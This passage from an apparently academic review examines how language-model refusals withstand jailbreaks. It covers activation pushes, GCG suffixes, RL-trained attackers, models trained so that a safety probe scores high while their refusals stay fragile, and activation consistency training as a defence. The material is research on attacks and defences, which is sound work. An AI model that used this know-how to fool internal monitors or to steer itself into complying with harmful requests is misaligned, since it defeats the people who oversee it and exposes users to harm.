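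LVS_ℓ(x) = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by a number close to zero. Jiang and colleagues take the median over all prompts so that a few extreme replies do not dominate. Because of the logarithm, the score corrects only weakly for the size of the push. For the same loss of harmlessness, increasing the length of the push from 20 to 400 only halves the score. Comparing models under pushes of the same relative size, as Jiang and colleagues did, is therefore safer. Interpreting the score also requires looking at the model's normal replies, because a model that already answers harmful requests has little harmlessness to lose and scores near 0.

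Any model will fail if its activations are disturbed enough, so Jiang and colleagues also applied random pushes within the same size limits. These produced harmful answers to at most 12% of prompts. The dissociated models were therefore vulnerable to pushes in particular directions rather than to any push of that size. The difference in LVS between the original and dissociated versions was clear for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen the confidence interval included zero.

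LVS is closer to a margin than to d′ because it depends on how easily a refusal turns into compliance and involves no benign requests. Some of this vulnerability extended to text attacks. GCG, which optimises a suffix, succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests in the dissociated Llama and 16% in the original. Fixed jailbreak wrappers succeeded more often against the dissociated Llama than against the original Llama, but less often against the dissociated Gemma than against the original Gemma.

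These results show that a high probe score does not guarantee a robust refusal. Other internal measurements could still detect the problem, because the probe read activations from the reply and the weakness was at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers at that position, the dissociated models' activations resembled those of an openly harmful version, as the training was designed to achieve. Measuring activations along the axis between the original and harmful versions did distinguish the dissociated models from the originals, but finding that axis required training a harmful version first.

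Jiang and colleagues describe their models as an existence proof, which leaves open whether ordinary training produces such models. The same tests on four released models with safety training found no large difference between targeted and random pushes. The difference was clearest in Qwen2.5 7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when pushed along the harmful direction and 8 of 60 when pushed along a random one.

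### Training models to resist displacement

A developer could also leave the separation alone and reduce how far a jailbreak moves the activations. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested this in five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. Both end with the same few formatting tokens, and the training minimises

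Σ ‖h_new(jailbreak) − h_old(plain)‖²

summed over all layers and those shared tokens. Here h_old is the original model's activation and h_new the activation of the model being trained. The model learns to process the jailbreak as the original model processed the plain request. A similar term for ordinary requests keeps their activations close to the originals.

In the signal detection model, this training reduces a, the number of standard deviations by which an attack lowers harmful scores. If a language model has d′ = 2 and a threshold at the midpoint, it refuses 16% of harmful requests under an attack that lowers their scores by 2 standard deviations. If training reduces that drop to 0.5, it refuses 69%, with d′ and the threshold unchanged.

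Shah and colleagues compared activation training with training each model to answer a jailbreak with the reply it had given to the plain request. Both methods worked well against fixed jailbreaks, and activation training reduced attack success to 4% or less in four of the five models. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Such attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models. Activation training cut the success rate to near zero in three models, while training on replies helped less consistently.

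The effect seems to arise before the model starts reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with text arguing for compliance, models with activation training still refused, while those trained on replies often complied.

Averaging the changes that training made to the activations gave one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the trained version made it comply with jailbreaks. At moderate strengths, adding the directions caused almost no refusals of benign requests, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them.

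These results suggest that displacement can matter independently of separation. Some of the shift towards refusal could also come from the models learning to refuse jailbreak wrappers themselves, because the benign training prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions without wrappers. The method depends on the original model refusing the plain request, since it copies how that model processed the request. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by a few points. Shah and colleagues warn that attackers with direct access to the model's gradients might still succeed.

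### Whether a causally tested direction could still predict robustness

A defender of the separation argument could reply that these experiments count mainly against scores measured along directions that do not control refusal. In INSEP, the whitened direction separated the groups but did not control refusal after training. The difference-in-means direction had controlled refusal in the original model, but removing it had almost no effect in the protected one. On this view, researchers should measure separation only along a direction shown to change refusals in the same model.

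Some evidence supports this reply. When Chang and colleagues gave one model another model's refusal scores, the difference between the two in which jailbreaks worked shrank by about half. In the dissociated Gemma, a push along the axis that revealed the weakness raised compliance from 0% to 96%, while a push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The direction used to distinguish the dissociated model therefore also controlled its behavior.

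The locked-layer experiment limits the reply. If a direction in Llama's first 18 layers controlled refusal before the harmful training, the model stopped refusing without any change in the scores along that direction. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the causal test after every round of training and also measure the threshold. The causal test requires collecting refusals, so an internal score would save less work than its supporters hope, although it could still avoid running thousands of jailbreaks. If several directions control refusal, the researcher would also need to measure separation along all of them together.

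Lee and colleagues came closest to testing an internal score as a forecast. They computed a Geometric Fragility Score before training models further on harmless examples, which can weaken refusals:

GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) |d_ℓ| (1 − |cos_ℓ|)

The sum runs over a model's L layers. For each layer ℓ, d_ℓ is the separation along a direction in which the chat model's activations vary more than its base model's, and cos_ℓ is the cosine similarity between that direction and the difference-in-means direction. Among the initially safe models, the one with the lowest fragility score complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on 200 examples.

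In this formula, a larger separation makes a model count as more fragile. But the result does not refute the reply, because the formula gives the least weight to directions close to the difference-in-means direction, which is the one most often shown to control refusal. The score also rises with the number of layers. Lee and colleagues trained only seven models in this way, so two unrelated measures would have at least a one-in-seven chance of being lowest for the same model. The experiment measured resistance to further training, which may differ from resistance to jailbreaks.

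A direct test would start from one model and train versions with narrower and wider gaps along a direction that controls refusal in each. The training in *HARC* should have widened such gaps, but it also taught the models to write refusals. Researchers would therefore need to give every version the same refusal training, set each to the same false alarm rate and apply the same jailbreaks to all of them.

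Suppose the false alarm rate is 5% and a jailbreak lowers the scores of harmful requests by 1 standard deviation. A version of the model with d′ = 2 would then refuse 26% of those requests. If the shift stays the same, a version with d′ = 3 should refuse 64%. If the jailbreak instead closes half the gap in each version, the second version should refuse 44%. If the second version also refused 26%, either the shift would have grown as much as the gap, or refusals would depend on something other than these scores.
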